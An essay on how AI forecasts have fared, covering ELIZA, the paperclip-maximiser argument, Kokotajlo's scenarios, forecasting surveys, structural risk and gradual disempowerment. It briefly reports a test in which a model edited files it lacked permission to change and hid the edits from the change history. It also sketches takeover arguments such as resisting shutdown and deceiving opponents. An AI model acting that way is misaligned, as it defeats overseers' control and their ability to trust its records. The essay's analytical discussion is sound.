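In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a simple program that held typed conversations in English. Ten years later, in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he warned that people were building computers so deeply into their institutions that they would be unable to remove them. He foresaw dependence on computers, and attachment to chatbots, while working with a program that worked almost nothing like today's AI systems.

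### Weizenbaum and his secretary

ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. According to *The Limits of Computation*, an article about Weizenbaum's work, the program scanned each sentence from left to right and looked up every word in a list of keywords. A rule attached to a matching keyword then broke up the sentence and turned it into a reply. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I" because people who talk about everybody usually mean somebody in particular, and ELIZA could then ask whom they were thinking of. He chose a therapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world and still keep a conversation going.

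Weizenbaum expected ELIZA to dazzle people but not to fool them. His secretary had seen him create it, but soon after she started using it, she asked him to leave the room to give her some privacy, as The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* recounts. He later wrote that short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

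Weizenbaum gave a stronger warning about institutions. In a passage that Carr (2008) quotes in *Eliza's World*, he wrote that a computer becomes indispensable once people have tied it so closely to a structure that they can't remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure". He admitted that this was "virtually a tautology", but thought it a useful reminder that bringing computers into some activities might be "an irreversible commitment". In his view, society could have survived after the war without computers, but government, business and industry embraced them so eagerly that the society they built could no longer do without them.

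Weizenbaum's forecast covers all three tests of dependence and has held up well, but like Butler, he was partly describing his own time. In the 1950s he worked at General Electric on a system that read cheques automatically for the Bank of America. Americans wrote eight billion cheques in 1952, twice as many as in 1943, and the banks were struggling to process them by hand. By 1976 a large bank could hardly have gone back to using clerks.

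Weizenbaum's warning was also very general. In a reply to Carr, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* replaced "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage, and it still seemed true. If the same words fit any successful technology, they don't show much foresight about computers. Kelly accepted that computers would become indispensable and that nobody could reverse the change, but he thought this was a reason to celebrate, judging by printing and writing. In Iklé's terms, he and Weizenbaum made the same data-prediction and opposite value-predictions.

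Weizenbaum's predictions about the machines were less accurate. He expected speech recognition to be so expensive that only governments and a few very large corporations could afford it, but even cheap smartphones now take dictation. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who liked the idea of automated therapy, imagined rows of computer terminals like large telephone booths, where people could talk to a therapist program for a few dollars a session. People now tell chatbots their troubles, but they use their phones. In 2023 OpenAI's head of safety wrote that after talking to ChatGPT about stress she "felt heard & warm".

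Both men therefore foresaw how people would use the machines but not the machines themselves. This fits the claim that prophets foresee dependence better than devices, but people quote Weizenbaum today because he was right, so he is another hand-picked case.

### The paperclip maximiser

The classic arguments that AI could destroy humanity also predate language models. Stephen Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and others worked them out mostly in the 2000s and early 2010s, when machine learning was best known for tasks such as ranking search results.

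The arguments have two premises. The first, orthogonality, is that we can't infer from a system's intelligence whether its goals are good. A stronger version is that we should treat an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, very few of which would leave room for people. The second, instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources, deceive opponents and avoid being switched off. In one of Bostrom's examples, people ask a very powerful AI to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be quite certain that it has counted them correctly, so it turns the whole solar system into equipment for checking.

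The paperclip maximizer has done badly so far as a forecast of AI systems. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) points out that language models learn by imitating human text, so their aims in conversation are roughly human ones. They have become excellent at reasoning without starting to maximise anything. In 2024 the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found only "grains of truth" in the logic of instrumental convergence. Peter Salib, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, has argued that a rational AI might not want to build a more powerful successor because, like human developers, it could not be sure that the AI it built would share its goals.

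Salib and his co-author think some of the danger remains. Companies now put language models through a second stage of training that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check. This is closer to how AlphaZero learned to play chess, often with strategies no human would choose, and it could pull a model's goals away from human ones. They also argue that even human-like AIs could be dangerous, since humans fight one another over scarce resources.

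Defenders of the classic arguments say that critics have misread them. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the older writers had expected machines to have great trouble understanding human values, and that GPT-4 understood them rather well. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a powerful AI to understand what people want, and had worried instead that it would not care.

Some recent behaviour supports the defenders. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the change history without being asked to. We would expect this kind of concealment from instrumental convergence, but hiding edits in one test falls far short of planning to take over the world.

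Their main forecast, about AI far more capable than people, has no date, so nobody can judge it yet. They did miss something about uptake. Much of the early discussion was about whether a laboratory could keep a dangerous AI in a "box", cut off from the internet, but companies connected their models to the internet and offered them to everybody.

### Kokotajlo's five years

Daniel Kokotajlo comes closer than anyone else to reversing the claim. In August 2021, when he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, he published *What 2026 looks like*, a history of the next five years of AI. This was a year after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 and fifteen months before it released ChatGPT. Kokotajlo wrote the most plausible 2022 he could think of, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He said he expected the real world to diverge from his story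 quickly.

His forecasts of systems were very good. He expected companies to train their models further to hold a conversation, and expected the resulting chatbots to be fun but erratic. He also expected everybody to be arguing by 2023 about whether the models really had common sense. He thought a single pass through a model was like a snap judgement, so he expected developers to have the model write "notes-to-self" that it could read on its next pass. They would also link many such steps into what he called "bureaucracies". In his example, one part would receive the instruction to buy a USB stick and pass it to another part, which would compare prices and make the purchase.

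Developers now call the notes "chain of thought" and the bureaucracies "agents". Kokotajlo expected the notes to work poorly in 2024, with models drifting into gibberish. He expected researchers in 2025 to care more about making models "run longer" before they answered than about making them bigger. That change came slightly sooner than he forecast, as OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. His entry for 2026 opens by announcing, correctly, the age of the AI assistant.

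He had followed a visible trend, much as Heinlein had. In Collier's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he says that he kept asking what the obvious next step would be once people had a model that predicted text well. He thinks he was lucky to get the years right.

He was less accurate about how developers would get there. He expected them to create agents by training language models on games, especially Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, which AI would play as well as human experts by 2025. Meta's program Cicero did well against people in 2022, though they did not know they were playing a machine. Companies instead created agents by training models on mathematics, programming and web research. He also imagined AI friends that would play video games with their users. He told Collier that he had not worked out how much it would cost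 to process all the images, or how little money the feature would bring in.

Kokotajlo's forecasts of uptake were too low. He predicted that excitement would fade in 2024 because chatbots had already won over most of the people who wanted one, and that a stereotype would develop of the lonely man whose only friend is a chatbot. But ChatGPT's weekly users doubled to 200 million in the nine months to August 2024. For 2026 he predicted that "hundreds of millions" would talk regularly to chatbots, and more than a billion people now use AI. He was right about much of what people would ask chatbots for, such as help with a cover letter.

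His worst predictions were about AI's effect on politics. He expected that by 2024 campaigns and foreign governments would be using language models to write propaganda, test it on readers and learn from the results. Companies would train chatbots and news feeds to nudge people towards approved opinions. The best of these tools would be expensive to build, so small businesses would rent Google's and accept the censorship that came with them. By 2026 four regimes would divide the internet: the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons would found a "Christian Coalition" with its own email, social network and payment processor.

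Much Western political conversation did move between platforms. Elon Musk bought Twitter, Donald Trump started Truth Social, and many people on the left moved from Twitter to Bluesky. But Americans of all parties still use the same email and payment companies, and mostly the same chatbots. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He suspects that he extrapolated from 2021, when technology companies were openly moderating political speech, and that they then lost enthusiasm for it. Collier added that models from different companies, even Chinese ones, tend to give similar answers to controversial questions because they learn from similar texts.

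Kokotajlo isn't sure he was wrong, since the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted or close to nothing. The forecast is very hard to score because it could be true without anybody noticing.

Some of his other forecasts about society came true. He predicted a "chip battle" in 2024 between the United States and China, with export controls and tariffs, and the American controls began in October 2022. He said AI would not have sped up world economic growth by 2026, and it hasn't noticeably. He also mentioned, in passing, "Harris' election" in 2024. Kamala Harris became the Democratic candidate but lost. Bell thought nobody could foresee point events of this kind.

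One of Kokotajlo's forecasts concerned both AI systems and their social effects. He expected users to constantly ask chatbots about their feelings, and companies to have the chatbots deny having any at first. He thought customers would find the denials boring, so chatbots would end up giving more interesting answers. Since then, Anthropic has decided not to make its model Claude flatly deny having feelings, while OpenAI, in Kokotajlo's description, presents ChatGPT more as a tool. Collier thought Anthropic had acted on principle rather than to win customers, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably overrated market pressure.

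### Marking the essay

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024 on Arb's scale for correctness. The reader marked 19 of the 35 predictions right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The share marked right fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The average mark was 1.43 out of 2, compared with 0.82 for Asimov, but Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average.

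The reader's impression was that Kokotajlo's technical predictions had done better than his predictions about society, and that he had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do. The reader spent only about an hour on the marking, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Scott Alexander, who also praised the predictions, is Kokotajlo's co-author. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed some exceptions.

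Kokotajlo's score also leaves out his boldest forecast, because he never finished the essay. He later commented that the story would have continued with AI taking over in 2027 and progress becoming explosive by about 2029, but he had found the takeover hard to write, so he published the rest first. It is too early to judge whether that part was right.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. In April 2025 he, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a much more detailed story. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research until, during 2027, its systems far surpass human researchers. One of the two endings is a disaster for humanity. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to surpass human researchers like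 this, but thought it more likely than not to happen later.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The paper reports how fast each measure moved as a percentage of its pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Overall, the quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

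The 65 per cent figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly grown as fast as predicted. The mean of all 15 is 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. To its credit, the paper uses a less flattering method, averaging within categories first to avoid giving computing power too much weight.

AI 2027 overestimated progress on some measures and underestimated it on others. It predicted that the best AI would solve 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue, its current rate of sales projected over a year, reached about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion, but the company reached a value of $500 billion in October 2025 rather than June. AI 2027 correctly predicted that AI agents would reach the public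 in mid-2025 and that few people would use them at first. It expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the forecasters later estimated the true gap at no more than two months. They also admitted that some of their accurate statements were already true when published.

In August 2026 they raised the overall figure to about 75 per cent, or between 70 and 90 depending on the method. AI had been advancing quickly, but they had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the new figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one.

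Their worst numerical error was now about public attention. They had used a survey to measure how many people thought AI was an important problem, and that number had hardly changed. They felt that people were obviously talking about AI more than they had a year earlier, and wondered whether they had picked a bad measure. They had also expected the Chinese government to combine the country's AI companies into one effort by mid-2026, and saw no sign that it had.

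A reviewer from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed a more sceptical timeline to *AI 2027*, was more struck by the story's resemblances to real events. In the story, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to program. Anthropic said much the same of Mythos, which had found thousands of serious security flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The Pentagon also signs contracts with OpenBrain in the story, and the authorities push out employees who sympathise with AI safety. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. After the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, the defence secretary declared it a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, and a federal judge blocked the order.

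The last of these parallels is loose. In the story, officials work closely with the company and get rid of individuals, whereas in 2026 they tried to get rid of the company. The reviewer admitted that a story's accuracy was hard to measure, but moved FutureSearch's estimate for the arrival of superhuman programmers from 2032 to 2031.

### Forecasts that came with numbers

A judge has much less freedom in scoring forecasts that are given as numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity. They included experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers.

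The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI. They had given probabilities for AI's scores on three tests, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts, and for the year in which AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached it in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across all four questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

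Forecasters are sometimes too optimistic about technology, as they were about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had predicted. Kokotajlo made a similar mistake when he expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024. Collier suggested that people who expect fast progress in AI underestimate how long it takes to build things, but Kokotajlo denied that this was a general rule.

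Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Their accuracy was also not clearly related to how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The organisers scored the tournament themselves, but they mostly had published figures to check the answers against. Most of the questions about wider effects, such as how many people will be in work, have no answers until 2030 or later, which limits the comparison between forecasts of systems and forecasts of social effects.

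The AI Digest, a website that explains AI, asked about both systems and effects at the end of 2024. Most of the 421 people who took part were early in their careers and expected very rapid progress, and half thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
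|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
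| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were very close on two of the five tests of ability and not far off on two more. They badly underestimated revenue and were badly wrong in the other direction about public opinion. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. But many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

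The survey's forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers posed by its models. The median forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that the rating for hacking would rise and 65 per cent for models acting on their own, and both ratings rose. The rating for help with biological and other weapons also rose, though forecasters had given this only a 30 per cent chance. Many of them hadn't expected a model to give real help to people with little training. A fourth question, about persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

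Epoch AI wrote its analysis with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so the organisers again scored their own survey, though again against outside figures. Epoch AI noted that forecasters had more past data to extrapolate from for test scores than for real-world effects, which would help to explain the difference.

Forecasters seem to have kept underestimating AI into 2026. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

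### Fifty-seven predictions by topic

The State of AI Report (2026) has the longest record that covers both systems and effects. This annual review publishes about ten predictions a year and marks them a year later. Of the 69 marked by 2026, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, a score of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for the partly right ones.

The authors found that they were better at predicting what technologists would do than what governments and dealmakers would do. They scored 75 per cent on industry and 63 per cent on research, but only 38 per cent on geopolitics and on investment. These figures cover 57 predictions made between 2018 and 2024, and some of the topics have only three or four. Sorting the same predictions into larger groups, and leaving out three about biology, gives a different picture:

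| Group | Predictions | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems (research, hardware) | 24 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 56% |
| Uptake and company behaviour (industry) | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| Wider effects (policy, geopolitics, investment, safety, media) | 20 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 55% |

The gap between systems and wider effects has almost disappeared. The grouping is rough, since several of the failed hardware predictions were about company mergers, and another judge could sort the predictions differently. The figures do not support a firm claim that the forecasts did better on either one.

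The authors also decided what counted as partly right, and they gave that grade to five of the ten predictions from 2025. One was that local opposition to data centres would sway some of the American elections in November 2026. They marked it partly right before those elections took place, because opponents of data centres had won primaries.

### Systems against effects

Forecasters who predicted both AI systems and their social effects generally did better on the systems. This was true of Kokotajlo in 2021, the AI Digest's forecasters, and to some extent *AI 2027*, while the *State of AI Report* did about equally well on both. The pattern agrees with Wise's finding about Americans before 1940 and counts against the idea that prophets foresee social change better than they foresee machines.

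The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of records. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 essay, led the work on *AI 2027* and runs an organisation that helped to analyse the survey, so these records share people and probably assumptions. In most cases the forecasters or their colleagues graded the forecasts. The forecasters were also predicting a few years ahead, and early versions of nearly everything they described already existed.

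Uptake falls between systems and social effects. Kokotajlo expected too few users, the AI Digest's forecasters expected too little revenue, and all of them expected more political upheaval or public alarm than occurred. Like the old forecasts of peace and shorter hours, the forecasts of a separate Mormon internet and a merged Chinese AI industry depended on coordinated action by many people or a government. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots could have led to a forecast of dependence, but he did not ask what skills they would lose or what would happen if the service stopped. The AI Digest's survey did not include those questions either.

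Five years is also a short time to judge a social forecast. The 2018 State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The 2019 report marked this wrong, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of the dispute. Kokotajlo's forecast about propaganda may also turn out to be late. Weizenbaum has had fifty years to be proved right. In 1981, five years after his book, banks and airlines could not do without computers, as was already true in 1976, and most American households had never owned one.

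## Should AI forecasts describe consequences or particular systems?

Recent AI forecasters were at least as accurate about systems as about social effects, but accuracy is only one reason to choose what to forecast. A company deciding when to strengthen its safeguards against hacking needs to know when its models will be able to hack. A ministry planning lessons for children who will start work in 2040 wants to know which skills employers will still pay for, and it can't know which models those children will use.

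The ministry needs forecasts of structural consequences, which are lasting changes in how a society works that do not depend on any one product or company. Three groups of writers have argued for thinking about AI this way.

### Harm without a culprit

People often sort the risks of AI into misuse, such as a forged video meant to disrupt an election, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out harm that comes from the situation in which people use a technology. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but the timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all. Some historians think this helped to turn a crisis into a general war.

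AI could weaken nuclear deterrence even if no AI system malfunctioned or fired a weapon. A country deters attack by keeping some weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI helped an enemy find submarines and missile launchers by sorting through sensor data, a government might fire early in a crisis for fear of losing them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe found the same kind of cause behind a seemingly simple accident. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned it off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

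In cases like these, replacing one engineer or one machine would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. If they are right, a forecaster could describe the danger without knowing which AI system will be in use. But they also thought the impact of technological change was "very hard to predict", like its direction and pace.

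Their claims are also hard to prove wrong. They gave no dates or probabilities, and the claim that AI raises the risk of nuclear war could still be true after a century of peace, because people might just have been lucky. A more testable forecast would be that at least two nuclear powers will put more of their missiles on high alert by 2035. Structural risk would also have vague boundaries if it were defined as the set of risks with especially important structural causes, according to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later discussion of the idea. The Uber crash, for example, had structural causes but was also an accident.

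### When machines no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made a more definite forecast. They think people could lose control slowly, without any AI plotting against them, whereas in most stories of AI catastrophe a powerful system seizes control suddenly.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to run. Companies need workers, and states need soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. People then earn less and have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want. States that collect their taxes from AI profits also need their citizens less, much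 as governments that live on oil revenue often ignore theirs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a democratic state tried to repair the economy by taxing AI and paying everybody an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. At the extreme, people could no longer get the resources they need to live.

Forster and Leinster worried that people would become unable to live without machines, while Kulveit's group worries that machines will no longer need people. Butler hoped machines would be kind because they would still need people. Like dependence, the outcome Kulveit's group forecasts could develop without any agreement. Preventing it would require rival companies and countries to agree, which forecasters have often expected too readily.

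The forecast by Kulveit and colleagues is hard to prove wrong. They propose measures including AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI become. But they give no dates and leave the thresholds as a question for research. Prosperity would not count against the forecast either, because in their milder scenario the economy booms, crime falls and public services improve while people's influence shrinks.

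The share of American output that goes to workers would make a better test. It has stayed at about 60 per cent for more than a century. If by 2040 AI could do most office work more cheaply than people can, but workers still received 60 per cent, the economic part of the argument would have failed. A forecaster who expects disempowerment could say now how far the share must fall, and by when, for the forecast to be right.

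The forecast by Kulveit's group also depends on how capable AI systems become, though not on which company or method succeeds. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume, openly or not, that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. If AI stopped at the level of a good assistant, companies would still need the people it assists.

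### Factories and clinical trials

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet rather than with a new and possibly superintelligent species. A "normal" technology in their sense can still transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can reorganise their work around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, they expected AI to come into use decades after it was invented.

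The history of electricity supports them. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but many at first used one big motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The large gains in American productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with a colleague in November 2026, when they announced a research group called STABL. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree with those who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and with those who want to fit AI into institutions as they are now. Their example is medicine, where some people predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases and others answer that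 clinical trials take years. Kapoor's group agrees that trials take years but asks whether they could be made faster.

That is good advice for a government, but if regulators follow it and shorten the trials, a forecaster who predicted slow change will be wrong, partly because people believed the forecast.

One part of their forecast could soon be checked. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and if reviewers start to accept the papers, the chasm is closing.

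The part about society has no such test. More than a billion people started using AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, which looks fast. Kapoor and colleagues could fairly reply that using a chatbot is not the same as reorganising a hospital. But unless they say in advance how much reorganisation by what date would contradict their view, they could give the same reply at almost any speed of adoption.

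### Why forecasters still need concrete systems

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* as a story because he thought that most serious discussion of AI's future was too abstract, and that a writer can learn from writing out one concrete example that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed. He and his colleagues similarly said that filling in the whole picture for *AI 2027* had raised questions they had not considered and had given critics something definite to disagree with.

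The method exposed a gap in 2021, when he found an AI takeover too hard to write. Someone who had only said that AI might take over would not have run into this difficulty.

Concrete stories can also expose gaps in forecasts of dependence. Suppose a forecaster says that hospitals will come to depend on AI to read scans. To describe a Tuesday night in 2033 when the service fails, she has to say whether a radiologist is in the building and whether he has read a chest scan unaided since he qualified. She also has to say whether the hospital may send its scans to another supplier, and whether that supplier rents space in the same data centre. She may realise she doesn't know the answers, though somebody could find them out.

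A forecaster who uses a story about the future may start to believe it. Each added detail makes the story more convincing but less likely to be true, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. She can avoid this by using the story to find questions, then assigning probabilities to the answers rather than to the story.

Developers and regulators need forecasts with dates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Safeguards take time to build, so each company has to estimate when its models will reach that level. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so officials need to know roughly how many models will exceed that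 threshold each year. A warning that AI will slowly weaken human influence does not help either group plan next year's work.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a regular survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks questions of this kind. The panel includes 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, and the institute also surveys superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of when an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The corresponding year was 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the median member of the public.

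Such forecasts can go out of date quickly. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete tasks that take an expert about 1.5 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The median expert surveyed expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

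Failing quickly is partly an advantage, because forecasters who learn within weeks that they were wrong can correct themselves, while someone who is wrong about AI's effect on democracy may not find out for twenty years.

These questions don't name a company, product or method. Finishing eight hours of software work is closer to a function than to a device, and any of several laboratories could build a system that does it. A forecast of when a system will do this therefore has the advantage Gilfillan saw in predicting functions, and it also gives planners the date they need. A forecast that a particular company's next model will do it is much riskier and mainly interests that company's customers and investors.

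### A test with three systems

A forecaster who cannot tell which system will win can still check how much the outcome matters. Suppose she is forecasting how large companies will get their AI in 2035. She gives a 50 per cent chance that they will rent a few very large models over the internet, 30 per cent that they will run downloadable models on their own computers, and 20 per cent that they will use small models built into ordinary office software.

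She then considers two consequences. One is that most large companies will be unable to handle a normal day's invoices without AI. The other is that a failure at one supplier will stop work at a third of large companies for a day. For each, she estimates the chance under each system:

| System in 2035 | Chance of the system | Invoices need AI | One failure stops a third of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
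| A few rented models | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Models on companies' own computers | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Small models inside office software | 20% | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | | 76% | 56% |

The overall figures come from multiplying the chance of each system by the chance of the outcome under that system, then adding the results. For the invoices, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.76. For the failure, it gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.56.

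Suppose she predicts that rented models will win and is wrong. Averaged over the other two systems, the chance that invoices need AI is still 72 per cent, so that forecast still holds, but the chance that one failure stops a third of companies drops to 22 per cent. Her figure of 56 per cent for that second consequence doesn't match the chance under any of the three systems. She would do better to publish the three separate estimates and watch which system is winning.

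The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, shows how much she would gain by knowing the system. It is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. If her estimates are right, she can expect to score about 0.18 on the invoices whether or not she knows the system. On the single failure, she can expect 0.25 if she doesn't know the system and 0.13 if she does.

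Both consequences are forms of dependence. Dependence on invoice handling is nearly the same under every system. A forecast of dependence on one supplier is a claim about infrastructure, which Forster got wrong.

A careless or vague forecast can easily pass this test. A forecaster who writes 75 per cent in every row will find her forecast perfectly robust, and so will one who predicts only that "AI will affect office work". Writing a short, concrete story for each row makes it harder to fill in the numbers without thinking. The table may also leave out the system that wins, as Gilfillan's forecast of the home theatre left out broadcasting. The forecaster can allow for this by adding a row for "something else". If she gives that row a 20 per cent chance, shrinks the other three in proportion, and uses 50 per cent for the invoices in that case because she has no idea what would happen to them,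 her 76 per cent falls only to 71.

### Making dependence a question that can fail

Nobody could ever mark the forecast "people will become dependent on AI" wrong. A forecaster can replace it with resolvable questions, one for each of the three tests of dependence, that each specify a measure, a date and a threshold.

| Test | Measure | Date | Threshold | What counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
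| Wide use | Share of American work hours in which people use generative AI, from a named survey | 2030 | 18% | Anything lower, even 17% |
| Harm from loss | Estimated direct cost to the 500 largest American companies of a single AI service failure lasting eight hours or more | By the end of 2031 | $5.4 billion in 2024 dollars | Such failures happen, but none costs that much |
| Missing alternatives | How many of 20 standard tasks the median programmer with under five years' experience finishes without AI in a day | 2032, compared with 2027 | A fall of at least a quarter | A smaller fall, no change or a rise |

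The threshold for wide use is the median forecast of the experts on the institute's panel. The median member of the public expected 10 per cent. The median expert gave a 75 per cent chance that the share would reach at least 9 per cent, so a forecaster could also ask about that lower figure.

Even this measure's starting value has been revised. Murphy and colleagues showed the panel a figure of 2 per cent, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range from 1.6 to 6.6 per cent for November 2024, and they now use the midpoint, 4.1. A value of 18 per cent is nine times the first figure but only about four times the second. The question therefore has to specify the survey, the method and what happens if the survey ends. Open Philanthropy warns that a long-range forecast can become impossible to check because agencies no longer reliably measure its subject.

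The threshold for harm is Parametrix's estimate of what the CrowdStrike failure cost the same group of companies in 2024. If no AI service fails for eight hours by the end of 2031, a judge should cancel the question. Otherwise a forecaster who predicted harm would lose because the suppliers were reliable, even if customers depended on them completely. The question also leaves out hospitals and schools, which would need separate questions.

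The question about alternatives is the hardest to set up because new programmers must be tested without AI in 2027, and by 2032 it will be too late to measure that baseline. The 2032 test should use a new group of beginners, because Bainbridge expected the problem to appear in the next generation. Lower scores would show that the alternative to AI had weakened, but would not prove that AI had caused it.

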